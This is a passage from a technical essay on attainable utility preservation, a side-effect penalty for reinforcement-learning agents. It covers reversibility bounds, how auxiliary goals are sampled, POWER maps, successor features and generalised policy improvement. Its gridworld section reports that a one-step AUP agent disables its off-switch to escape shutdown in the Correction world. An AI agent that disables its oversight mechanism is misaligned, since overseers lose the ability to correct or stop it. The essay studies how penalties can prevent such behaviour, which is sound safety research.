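For one class of actions, the choice of goals hardly matters. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if an agent can get from state s to state s′ and back again, the two states have similar optimal values under every reward function. Suppose the agent can certainly reach s′ from s in k₁ steps, and s from s′ in k₂ steps, and let k be the larger of the two. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

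$$\left|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent in s can walk to s′ and then do whatever is best from there. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so V\*_R(s) is at least γ^k₁ · V\*_R(s′). The value of s′ can therefore exceed the value of s by at most (1−γ^k₁) · V\*_R(s′). Since V\*_R(s′) is at most 1/(1−γ), this difference is at most (1−γ^k₁)/(1−γ). The same argument in the other direction covers the case where s has the higher value.

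When γ is 0.9 and each state is one step from the other, the limit is 1, out of a maximum value of 10. The penalty has one more factor of γ, so it is at most 0.9. In the first section's example, the robot's step into the side passage changed both auxiliary Q-values by exactly 0.9. For more patient agents, the limit is small relative to the maximum value. At γ = 0.996, two states that are ten steps apart differ by at most 9.8 out of 250.

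This result is stronger than the previous section's limit on differences in POWER because it applies to each goal separately. If no goal's value changes by more than a small amount, neither does the average over any sample, whether it contains five goals or five thousand. But the result requires that getting back is certain. At γ = 0.996, a 1% chance of never getting back raises the limit for neighbouring states from 1 to about 3.5.

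For moves that the agent can't undo, the limit rises to 1/(1−γ), which is the most that any two values can differ, so the theorem provides no information. An irreversible move may change every goal's value or hardly any. For example, if two one-way doors open onto the same corridor, going through either is irreversible, but the two doorways differ in value by at most 1 under any reward function, because everything after the first step is the same. Turner proves a general version of this, in which the limit depends on how much the futures available from the two states overlap.

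Sampling is less reliable for detecting the harm of smashing the vase. As γ approaches 1, the state that a random goal rewards most, out of the six, is as likely to have a broken vase as a whole one, so half of all goals lose nothing in the long run if the vase is smashed. A single auxiliary goal therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of not registering the damage. The chance that no goal in the sample registers it is 1 in 32 with five goals and about one in a billion with 30. But if only one goal in five registers the damage, the average includes only a fifth of that goal's loss.

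Sampling a few goals can't reverse the ranking of two actions when one removes every option the other removes, and more. Suppose one action leaves the agent with some of the options it would have had by waiting, and a second leaves it with only some of those. Turner shows that, as γ approaches 1, for every goal, the second action reduces the agent's ability to achieve it at least as much as the first does. A small sample may still give both actions the same penalty.

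### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the worlds, and for rescuing a vase in the fifth, Offset. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect under test, but the agent never observed this deduction.

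By default they drew 30 auxiliary rewards for each trial, giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-values for these rewards over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random for the first 4,000. The discount factor was 0.996. These are the outcomes at suitable settings:

| World | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, one-step comparison | AUP, several-step comparison |
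|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet that was already moving towards a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

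In Options, the quickest route to the goal pushes the crate into a corner, and the agent can't get it back out. AUP agents took a longer route that left the crate movable. The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues later reported that AUP needed about five to perform well in Options. *Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that Options had significantly more states than the other worlds and that performance there suffered most when few goals were sampled.

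Five goals can't guarantee an error below 0.61 in the estimated average over all goals, so guaranteed accuracy can't explain the agents' success. Most steps around the crate are easy to undo, which keeps their penalty small for any goal, so the sample only had to show that pushing the crate into the corner was noticeably worse. These results also include errors in the learned Q-values. Performance in Options fell as γ approached 1, which the researchers attributed to the extra experience needed to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

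In one reported case, sampling introduced no error. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could collect no auxiliary reward, so every auxiliary Q-value for that move was zero. The total change in auxiliary Q-values therefore equaled their sum for doing nothing. Because the 2019 formula divided the change by that sum, the penalty was exactly λ for any sample of goals. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal square.

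In Correction, the agent was switched off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. The one-step version of AUP disabled the switch because it misses delayed effects like this one.

Sampling more goals would not have helped, because every goal in the sample understates the effect of escaping shutdown. The agent can move from the waiting state to the disabled one in a single step, so half of the reversibility argument applies. Disabling the switch immediately therefore raises any goal's value by at most about 1 out of 250. Only the version that looked several steps ahead did not disable the switch.

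### Whether optimal values correlate across goals

Turner and colleagues inferred from the success of five goals that the optimal values of different reward functions are probably correlated. If the values were unrelated, they argued, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of reward functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Turner repeats the observation about five goals in the 2022 thesis but leaves out the sentence saying that it supports correlation.

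The argument leaves out the absolute value in the penalty. A goal that gains from a side effect adds to the penalty just as a goal that loses does, so an auxiliary goal doesn't have to resemble the right goal or lose from the same actions. In the example of the two rooms, the changes in value are uncorrelated across goals, yet a sample of five goals almost always produces a substantial penalty. We would therefore expect the success in Options if values are correlated, but also if irreversible actions simply change most values in one direction or the other.

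AUP needs a weaker kind of correlation, between the sizes of the changes. An action that hardly changes the auxiliary goals' values should hardly change the value of the designers' goal. The reversibility theorem guarantees this for moves that are easy to undo. For irreversible moves, whether this holds depends on the world, as the example of the agent with 20 absorbing states shows.

The stronger claim, that the same states are good for most goals, is also possible to test. Take two reward functions drawn independently from 𝒟 and compute how their optimal values vary together across a set of states. Averaged over all such pairs, the covariance is

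$$\mathbb{E}_{R_1,R_2}\left[\operatorname{Cov}_s\left(V^*_{R_1}(s), V^*_{R_2}(s)\right)\right] = \operatorname{Var}_s\left(V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s)\right)$$

The goals are drawn independently, so the average of a product is the product of the averages. Two random goals therefore tend to favour the same states exactly to the extent that average optimal value differs between states. If that average is the same everywhere, as it is among equally distant states in Ofer's branching tree, the two goals have no correlation on average.

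In states A, B and C from the previous section, which offer one, two and three absorbing states, the scaled optimal values average 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 across goals as γ approaches 1. The variance of these averages is about 0.011, while the variance of a single goal's values across the three states averages 0.050. The values for two random goals therefore share only about 22% of their variation, even though C offers three times as many options as A. Adding a shutdown state, where the reward is zero under every goal, raises the share to 72%. A few states that are bad under every goal can make optimal values look highly correlated even when they are only weakly correlated across the other states.

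Turner and colleagues repeated the hypothesis in 2020, after a single goal built by an encoder had reduced side effects in SafeLife. They suspected that destroying patterns in the game lowers optimal value for a wide range of reward functions, so the loss usually shows up in any one of them. They added that this correlation across reward functions might explain why earlier researchers had been able to train one network to predict values for many goals.

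A network could succeed at that without any correlation between goals. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states the agent will visit, and the weights depend only on how the world moves from state to state. Two states with similar futures therefore have similar values under every reward function, but two reward functions can still rank those futures in opposite orders.

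*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) studies this case in 100 randomly generated worlds. Representations trained to predict values for five random rewards seemed to capture more about the transitions between states than those trained on one. This is evidence that random goals reveal the structure of a world, which is useful to AUP, but not that they favour the same states. With a fixed policy, independent rewards with the same mean, and no shutdown, the average value is the same in every state, so the formula above gives a covariance of zero. Under those conditions, any average correlation between optimal values has to come from the agent's ability to choose.

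*Attainable Utility Preservation* considers another explanation for the gridworld results, that AUP roughly preserves access to states. If so, larger worlds should need many more goals, because each random reward function mainly tests access to its few best states. Small samples performed poorly in Options, which fits this explanation, but the worlds also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence. AUP later succeeded with one goal in SafeLife, which the essay takes as evidence against the explanation. But that goal came from an encoder, which gives related rewards to similar observations, so the result doesn't show how many independent rewards over states a large world would need.

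### Sampled maps of POWER

Experimenters can also measure directly how the average varies from state to state. The company Gladstone AI developed POWERplay, an open-source tool that estimates POWER, and used it to map several gridworlds. The tool draws many reward functions, with an independent uniform reward for every state, solves the gridworld for each one, and averages the results. Because it computes the best policy for each sampled goal, it avoids errors from learned Q-values, and the remaining error comes mainly from sampling.

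On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. In a maze of 31 cells, with a discount factor γ of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. An exact calculation gives the same order. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters, so POWER is the expected value of the best reward the agent can reach in one step. Including staying put, the agent can choose between two cells at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so POWER is 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

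A small sample would often get this order wrong. If a junction and a corridor cell have no neighbours in common, a single random goal gives the corridor cell the higher value with probability 3/7. A sample of five goals ranks the corridor cell higher about a third of the time. It takes roughly 100 goals to separate 3/4 from 4/5 with reasonable confidence. A few goals may be enough to tell that an action has shut the agent down, but they are not enough to reliably compare two states that both offer several options.

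The map also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, POWER in the maze was highest in a few cells near the centre, from which the agent could get anywhere quickly, and being at a junction mattered less. The differences between cells must also be small, because the agent can always walk back. Under any goal, the scaled values of two cells ten steps apart differ by less than 0.1.

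The company also ran experiments with two agents in the same maze, one standing for a human and the other for an AI that learns much faster, each with independent goals. The human's POWER tended to be lower in the states where the AI's was higher. Even if optimal values correlate across one agent's goals, that correlation doesn't extend to another agent's ability to achieve its own goals. Sampling more goals would therefore not make the AUP penalty a measure of what people can still do for themselves.

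## What rewards built from features determine

The results on sampling assumed that every state has its own reward. In a large world, the auxiliary rewards are instead closely related feature rewards. If we know how much of each feature a policy collects, we know that policy's value under all of them. But the agent's optimal values for the individual features don't determine its optimal value for every mixture, because different mixtures can call for different policies.

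### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name *successor features* to the discounted totals of each feature that a policy is expected to collect:

$$\psi^\pi_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \varphi_i(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

There is one total for each feature, and ψ^π(s) denotes the whole list. The value of the policy under a feature reward R_w follows by changing the order of two sums:

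$$V^\pi_{R_w}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\varphi_i(s_t)\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\psi^\pi_i(s) = w\cdot\psi^\pi(s)$$

The value is the sum of each weight times its matching total. The same identity holds for Q-values when the first action is also fixed.

For example, the robot in the six-state room could have two features. The first is 1 at the desk and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The robot starts in the doorway, and γ is 0.9.

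| Policy | Desk total | Vase total | Value for weights (1, 0) | Value for weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the desk, then stay | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Passage to the desk, then stay | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| Stay in the doorway | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The two totals are enough to evaluate each policy on any other mixture. If both weights are positive, for example, the passage is better than the straight route whenever the vase's weight is more than a tenth of the desk's.

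An agent can learn these totals with standard methods by treating each feature as a reward, because the total from a state is the feature's present amount plus γ times the expected total from the next state. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes this as separating the dynamics of the world from the reward weights. When the goal changes, only the weights change, so the agent can re-evaluate an old policy without new experience.

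If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the totals are discounted visit counts, which Turner and colleagues compared in their theorem about POWER. The *span*, the set of rewards that some choice of weights can express, then contains every reward function over states. An encoder with d outputs reduces each list of visit counts to d numbers. Two policies with the same d numbers have the same value under every feature reward, even if they behave differently.

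### The best policy changes with the weights

Successor features evaluate a fixed policy, but AUP needs optimal values. The optimal value for a feature reward is the highest of these products over all policies:

$$V^*_{R_w}(s) = \max_\pi\; w\cdot\psi^\pi(s)$$

For each policy, the product is a linear function of the weights. Optimal value is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex in the weights. If the world has finitely many states and actions, optimal value consists of linear pieces that meet at creases. A single policy is optimal throughout each piece, and the optimal policy changes at the creases.

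Convexity means that the optimal value for the average of two goals is at most the average of their optimal values. This is because each goal on its own can have its own best policy, while a mixture needs one policy for both. In the room, the optimal value is 9 for the desk alone and 10 for the vase alone. For the sum of the two rewards it is 18.1 rather than 19, because the robot loses a step at the desk by sparing the vase.

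The single-feature values therefore set an upper bound on the value of a mixture with non-negative weights. If the features are also non-negative, the single-feature values set a lower bound too, because the agent can always pursue one feature and ignore the others. They don't determine where the value falls between these bounds. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives similar bounds for combinations of tasks and reports that agents learn a combined task more efficiently when they use them. But AUP relies on small differences between values, and the bounds can be too far apart to show them.

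Suppose an agent can choose one of three options and then has no more choices. The options have feature totals of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The first two each provide only one feature, and the third is a compromise. Now suppose some action would remove the compromise.

| Goal (weights) | Best value with all three options | Best value without the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
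| Second feature only (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both equally (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1 |

An AUP agent with one auxiliary reward per feature would incur no penalty for removing the compromise. Those two rewards span every mixture of the features, but their optimal values don't depend on whether the compromise exists. If both single-feature values are 1, the equal-weight value could be anything from 1 to 2, depending on what the compromise offers.

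Random weights do better. The compromise is best when 0.6(w₁ + w₂) exceeds both w₁ and w₂, which happens when the smaller weight is more than two thirds of the larger. Such weights fill a third of the unit square, so if both weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in SafeLife, one random goal registers the loss with probability 1/3. With eight random goals, the probability that at least one registers it is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 0.96.

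However, the loss may be small even for the goals it affects. It is 0.2 for the weights (1, 1) and falls to zero at the edges of the region where the compromise is best. Averaged over the square, it is 1/45, or about 0.02, compared with an average optimal value of about 0.69. Losing one of the specialised options reduces the average optimal value by 2/45, twice as much, although each of the three options is best for exactly a third of goals.

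A designer who knew about the three options could choose better weights than random draws would. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) together detect the loss of any one option, because each option is the single best choice for one of these goals. But in a large world, nobody knows the options in advance, and the most informative weights differ from state to state.

Even the optimal values for every possible weight vector don't reveal all of an agent's options. If the compromise had totals of (0.5, 0.5), its value would always be halfway between the values of the other two, so no weights, positive or negative, would make it strictly better than both. Suppose each policy's totals are plotted as a point, with a rubber band stretched around all the points. The optimal values for all weight vectors determine the shape of the band, but not which points lie inside it. An agent could lose every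 policy inside the band without changing any feature goal's optimal value, so neither the AUP penalty nor an average over weights would reflect the loss.

### Values for mixtures cannot be read off

Researchers who want robots to combine skills have run into the same difficulty. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem much like the three-option example. A simulated point moves around a square with three target areas, which give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two tasks. After learning each task separately, the agent has to do well on an equal mixture of the two, where the compromise area gives 0.75 and the specialised areas give 0.5.

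The simplest method averages the Q-values of the two tasks. It did poorly, because both sets of Q-values favoured moving down and to the left, towards the part of the square with the two specialised areas. Averaging values actions as if the agent could collect both rewards at once. The average is always at least as high as the true Q-value for the mixture, and the excess is largest where the best later actions differ between the two tasks.

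Hunt and colleagues showed that subtracting a correction for this later disagreement gives the exact answer, and agents that learned the correction went to the compromise area. But the correction has to be learned, which is much harder with more than two tasks. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the correction to other ways of combining rewards and proves that it is itself the optimal value function of a further task, so finding the value of a mixture from its parts still involves solving a new problem.

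*Will it Blend?* (2018) identifies an exception, a setting in which the exponentials of optimal Q-values combine linearly, so an agent can compute the values for collecting purple or blue objects directly from the values for each colour. Hunt and colleagues point out that exact results like this need stronger assumptions about the environment. Tasks that require two things at once, such as collecting objects that are both blue and square, don't generally have this property. For these tasks, averaging the Q-values gave a good approximation, presumably because an agent that heads for a blue square is doing well on both the colour task and the shape task. Averaging fails when the goals call for different actions, which is also when the option of a compromise matters most.

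### Reusing policies the agent already has

If an agent already has several policies, successor features let it evaluate all of them on a new mixture at almost no cost. *Generalised policy improvement* (GPI) turns these evaluations into a better policy. In each state, the agent considers each possible first action followed by each of its old policies, and takes the first action of the best combination:

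$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_j\; w\cdot\psi^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

It repeats this choice in every state it reaches. Barreto and colleagues proved that if the evaluations are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state.

GPI can do much better than the old policy alone. Suppose the robot in the room has learned only the best policy for the desk, which takes it straight there and smashes the vase, and the new goal gives equal weight to the desk and the vase. Following the old policy is worth 10. With GPI, the robot also evaluates stepping into the passage and following the old policy from there, which takes it to the desk with the vase intact. This is worth 18.1, the optimal value.

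GPI fails when a good option requires several steps that none of the old policies would take. Suppose the compromise from the three-option example is two steps away, at the end of a corridor, while the specialised options are one step away and γ is 0.9. Halfway along the corridor, both single-feature policies turn back, since 0.81 × 1 is more than 0.9 × 0.6. GPI therefore values entering the corridor only as a detour to a specialised option. For equal weights, it chooses a specialised option worth 0.9 over the compromise, which is worth 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972. If a designer used GPI to estimate the AUP penalty for blocking the corridor, the estimate would be zero.

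GPI also missed the compromise in the moving-point experiment and in a similar one with a simulated robot arm, but it mostly found the compromise with a jumping ball and a four-legged robot. Hunt and colleagues report that its performance depended noticeably on how strongly training rewarded random behaviour. This may be because more random policies sometimes reach the compromise by chance.

The connection with AUP is more direct when the features are other tasks' rewards. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, observe that the successor features are then ordinary Q-values, which measure how well each task's policy does on every task. With n auxiliary rewards, this gives an n-by-n table for each state and action. AUP uses only the diagonal, which holds each policy's value on its own reward.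 The other entries contain extra information about mixtures, but they would not help in the corridor example. At the starting point, blocking the corridor changes only the entries for entering it, which neither policy does.

### The error bound for GPI

How far GPI can fall short depends on whether the agent has already solved a similar goal. Suppose it has optimal policies for the weight vectors w₁ to wₙ (each now a whole list of weights), and its estimated Q-values for those policies on the new goal are off by at most ε. Barreto and colleagues proved that, for a new weight vector w,

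$$Q^*_{R_w}(s,a) - Q^{\text{GPI}}_{R_w}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varphi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\| + \varepsilon\right)$$

Here ‖w − w_j‖ is the ordinary distance between two weight vectors, and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector in any state.

The proof compares the new goal with the nearest solved one. The two rewards differ by at most φ_max‖w − w_j‖ in any state. Over an infinite future, this difference can change the optimal value by at most φ_max‖w − w_j‖/(1 − γ). It can change the old policy's value by as much in the opposite direction, which accounts for the factor of 2. GPI does at least as well as the old policy, apart from errors in its estimates.

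The bound is very loose. When the robot switches from the desk goal to the equal mixture, the distance is 1 and φ_max is √2, so with exact estimates the bound is about 28. The highest possible value under the new goal is 20, and GPI loses nothing. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1, the robot would need a solved goal within 0.035 of every new one. Covering the unit square of weights this closely takes at least 255 solved goals, although two policies, the straight route and the passage, are enough to act optimally for every goal in the square.

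The agents also did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues trained agents on 250 tasks in a four-room house, where three classes of object had random rewards between −1 and 1. Agents with successor features and GPI earned over twice as much reward on average as agents that reused old policies by another method. Those agents earned about twice as much as agents that learned each task from scratch. Training a simulated robot arm on four target positions also improved its performance on eight positions it had never trained on.

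Later work adds terms to the bound, which still depends on distance. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) covers agents that must learn the features, totals and weights together, and its bound includes errors in all three. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also allows the dynamics of the world to change, and adds a term for the size of the change.

### Policies that cover every mixture

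In a finite world, a finite set of policies is enough to guarantee optimal behaviour for all possible weight vectors, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and many weight vectors share a best one. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, instead took the bound to imply that this guarantee requires policies for all possible weight vectors, which is impractical because there are infinitely many.

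A *convex coverage set* is a set of successor features that includes those of an optimal policy for every weight vector. In the rubber-band picture, it consists of the corners of the band that score highest under some allowed weights. In the three-option example, it contains all three options, but if the compromise's totals were (0.5, 0.5), the other two options would be enough.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, proved that GPI over the policies in such a set is optimal for every mixture. Their method for finding the set starts with the single-feature goals. It then checks the mixtures where the best known policy changes from one to another, because the largest possible improvement is always at one of them.

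In the three-option example, with weights that add up to 1, the two specialised options are both worth 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5). Solving that goal finds the compromise, which is worth 0.6. The creases are now at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Solving those two goals finds nothing better, so the set is complete after five goals.

In a 10-by-11 gridworld, a submarine must trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. GPI over the first three policies the method learned reproduced the whole coverage set. In a robot-arm task with four features, five rounds of training were enough for the method, and competing methods had not matched it after 15.

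The guarantee holds only if the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, the successor features are exact, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Rescaling can make the weights add up to 1, but an agent that should avoid a feature needs a negative weight on it. A designer can avoid negative weights by adding the negative of each feature as another feature, which doubles the number of features.

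Another condition matters more for AUP. Alegre and colleagues measure optimality by averaging over the states where the agent may start, so an optimal policy can still act badly in states it never reaches. AUP needs the optimal values of its auxiliary goals in whatever states the main task leads to, including states that the best policies for those goals may never reach. The guarantee covers such states only if the agent sometimes starts in them.

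If the set is incomplete, the guarantee is weaker. GPI's loss is at most the largest loss from using the best single policy in the set, and it also satisfies the distance bound above.

The main practical problem is that the number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alver and Precup showed that n policies are enough for n features, but their result requires that the world is deterministic, that each feature is either absent or present in a fixed amount, and that the agent can collect all of one feature without touching the others. It also covers only undiscounted total reward, so collecting something now counts the same as collecting it much later. AUP's values are discounted, and in the room, the passage matters only because of a one-step delay. Alver and Precup's policies did poorly when Alegre and colleagues tested them in a four-room world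 with discounting.

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reduction. GPI uses the same weights in every state. An *option keyboard* adds a *meta-policy*, a learned rule that chooses GPI's weights in each state, which can differ from the actual goal's weights.

In the corridor example, the meta-policy can start with the weights (−1, −1), as if both features were bad. Entering the corridor is then the best choice because it delays collecting either feature. Halfway along, the meta-policy switches to (1, 1), and GPI takes the compromise. Switching the weights lets two policies reach an optimum that plain GPI could reach only with a third.

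The 2025 paper proves that its method finds a set of policies no larger than the coverage set, together with a meta-policy that is optimal for every weighted sum of the features. The weights must still be non-negative and add up to 1, and the meta-policy must be trained to convergence. In a mining-cart task with three features, two or three policies gave near-optimal results. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, the method's advantage over the 2022 method grew as the number of features rose from two to eight.

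This doesn't mean AUP could work with as few auxiliary goals, because the smaller set works when the meta-policy has learned what to do for many different mixtures. In the corridor, the agent finds the compromise while training the meta-policy, and the optimal values of the two original goals still contain no information about it.

### Rewards outside the span

Everything so far concerns goals that some choice of weights can express. The designers' eventual reward function R may not be one of them. Let R_w be a feature reward that approximates it, and let δ be the largest error, max|R(s) − R_w(s)| over all states. Under any fixed policy, the two values differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, and the same limit applies to the best policies:

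$$\left|V^*_R(s) - V^*_{R_w}(s)\right| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Barreto and colleagues prove this for Q-values as a step in proving their GPI bound. AUP uses the difference that an action makes, which depends on two values whose errors could have opposite signs. The present state's reward cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, so the error in the difference is at most 2γδ/(1−γ).

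With long horizons, these limits are large compared with the effects AUP has to detect. Suppose δ is 0.05, on a scale where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit on the error in a value is 0.5 when γ is 0.9, and 12.5 when γ is 0.996, the discount factor used in the 2019 gridworlds. Both limits are 5% of the highest possible value. But by the reversibility theorem, a move that the agent can undo in one step changes any value by at most 1, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.996, an error within the limit could therefore make a harmless step look like a serious loss, or the reverse.

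The actual error is often far smaller, because the bound assumes the largest error at every step. If the approximation is wrong in only one state, and the agent can visit that state at most once, the value is off by at most 0.05, or 1/250 of the bound. If the approximation is too low by 0.05 everywhere, the value is off by the full 12.5, but the error is the same after every action and cancels out of the penalty. We can therefore add any constant to R_w before measuring δ.

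In other cases the error equals the bound. One example uses the encoder from the first section whose only output is 1 at the desk. The designers want the vase to stay whole, so their reward is 1 while it is whole and 0 after it breaks. The encoder's output is the same whether or not the vase is whole, so the best approximation, with a constant added, is 0.5 everywhere, and δ is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the bound on the error in the difference is 9. Smashing the vase lowers the Q-value of the designers' goal from 10 to 1 but doesn't change the approximation's Q-value, so the error is also 9. The approximate reward is 0.5 too low while the vase is whole and 0.5 too high after it breaks.

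Barreto and colleagues (2018) add the same largest error to the bound for GPI. The loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the sum of the largest gap between the true reward and the approximation, the largest gap between the approximation and the nearest solved goal, and the error in the estimated Q-values. They take this to suggest that performance should degrade gracefully as goals move away from the span. That seems right for small errors, but the vase example shows that a single missing feature can produce an error too large for the bound to be useful.

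Designers commonly choose the weights by minimising the average squared error over states the agent has seen, as Di Ventura and colleagues describe, but the bound depends on the largest error. If broken vases are rare in the data, a fit can have a low average error and still be completely wrong about them. The bound then depends on the states that had the least influence on the fit.

A goal can also lie outside the span even when its reward depends only on the features. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, give the example of a reward that peaks when a feature is close to some preferred value. Suppose a robot can fix a room's temperature permanently at 0, 0.5 or 1, the only feature is the temperature, and the people in the room want 0.5. Every feature reward values 0.5 exactly halfway between the other two settings, so losing it doesn't change the optimal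 value for any feature goal, but it leaves the people with no setting they value.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda avoid this by learning how often each combination of feature values will occur, with discounting, instead of the features' totals. An agent can then evaluate a policy on any reward that depends on the features, linear or not. When the features take a limited number of values, this is equivalent to having a separate indicator feature for each combination. If each of the three temperatures has its own indicator, the middle setting is no longer halfway between the others, so its loss shows up under a goal that puts most weight on it. However, ten features with three values each would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, indicators.

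The option keyboard can handle some goals outside the span without new features. Alegre and colleagues (2025) prove that it can represent the best policy for such a goal if, in every state, the best action is also best for some weighted sum of the features. In one of their experiments, an agent using the keyboard succeeded at collecting all the items of one type before touching the other, a goal that no fixed weights can express. However, the condition concerns actions, and AUP depends on values. An agent may be able to act well for a goal even though losing the ability to achieve it would not change the agent's value for any auxiliary reward.

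## When power over feature goals follows power over all goals

A goal outside the span of the features can be worth much more or much less to an agent than the nearest feature reward. The gap is easier to bound for averages over many goals. Suppose that rewards are *white noise*, meaning that each state's reward is an independent Gaussian draw, and that the feature weights have a matching distribution. Then the average over feature rewards never exceeds the average over all rewards in any state, and the gap is at most the agent's average ability on the part of each reward that the features leave out.

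### Splitting each reward in two

In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) defines white noise relative to a dataset of states the agent has visited. If a state s makes up a share ρ(s) of the data, its reward has mean zero and variance 1/ρ(s). Rare states therefore tend to have the most extreme rewards, whether positive or negative. A state that makes up 0.1% of the data typically has a reward ten times as large in magnitude as one that makes up 10%. In the examples below, all states are equally common and each reward has variance 1.

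Any reward function R splits into the feature reward that fits it best, by average squared error over the data, and a remainder ξ:

$$R = R_w + \xi, \qquad w = (\operatorname{Cov}\varphi)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[R(s)\,\varphi(s)\right]$$

Here φ(s) is the list of features of s, and Cov φ is the matrix of average products of pairs of features. R_w is the projection of R onto the span of the features.

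Suppose a robot can stay permanently in any of several rooms and leave the lamp there on or off. The encoder has one output per room, equal to 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere, whether the lamp is on or off. If a reward function gives 3 in the left room with the lamp on and 1 with it off, its projection gives 2 in both cases, leaving a remainder of 1 with the lamp on and −1 with it off.

With white noise, the projection and the remainder ξ are statistically independent. Knowing the weights w therefore gives no information about ξ, which still averages zero in every state. So the average of all the reward functions that share the same w is R_w.

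### The lower bound and the shortfall

Fix the weights and let the remainder vary. An agent that can choose a different policy for each remainder does at least as well, on average, as one that must use the same policy for all of them. With a single policy, only the average reward matters, and that is R_w. In symbols:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\max_\pi V^\pi_{R_w+\xi}(s)\right] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[V^\pi_{R_w+\xi}(s)\right] \;=\; V^*_{R_w}(s)$$

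This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Optimal value is convex in the reward function for the same reason it is convex in the feature weights. Averaging both sides over w gives the lower bound.

The upper bound is simpler. No policy can earn more from R_w than the best policy for R_w, or more from ξ than the best policy for ξ, so V\*_R(s) is at most V\*_{R_w}(s) + V\*_ξ(s). Putting the two together,

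$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[V^*_{R_w}(s)\right] \;\le\; V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w\left[V^*_{R_w}(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[V^*_{\xi}(s)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the feature average, and the last term is the *remainder average*, the agent's average ability on goals that the features cannot express. The *shortfall*, which is the full average minus the feature average, is therefore between zero and the remainder average. Exchanging the two parts in the same argument shows that the remainder average is also a lower bound on the full average.

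Geometers call a maximum of this kind, over a fixed set of lists, a support function. *Continuous and Random Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes* (2008) notes that support functions are sub-additive and convex. Sub-additivity gives the upper bound here, and convexity gives the lower one.

The bounds carry over to POWER. White-noise rewards average zero in the present state, so subtracting that state's reward changes neither average optimal value. POWER is therefore the average optimal value times (1−γ)/γ. Turner and colleagues restrict POWER to bounded rewards so that the average exists. Gaussian rewards are unbounded, but the average still exists in a finite world because the best of finitely many Gaussian draws has a finite mean.

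The table shows how this applies to the robot with the lamp, depending on how many rooms it can choose from. All four quantities are in units of POWER, and each room has two absorbing states.

| Rooms on offer | POWER over all goals | Feature average | Shortfall | Remainder average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

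With one room, all of the robot's power comes from the lamp, and the feature average is zero. With three rooms, the feature average is still less than half of the total.

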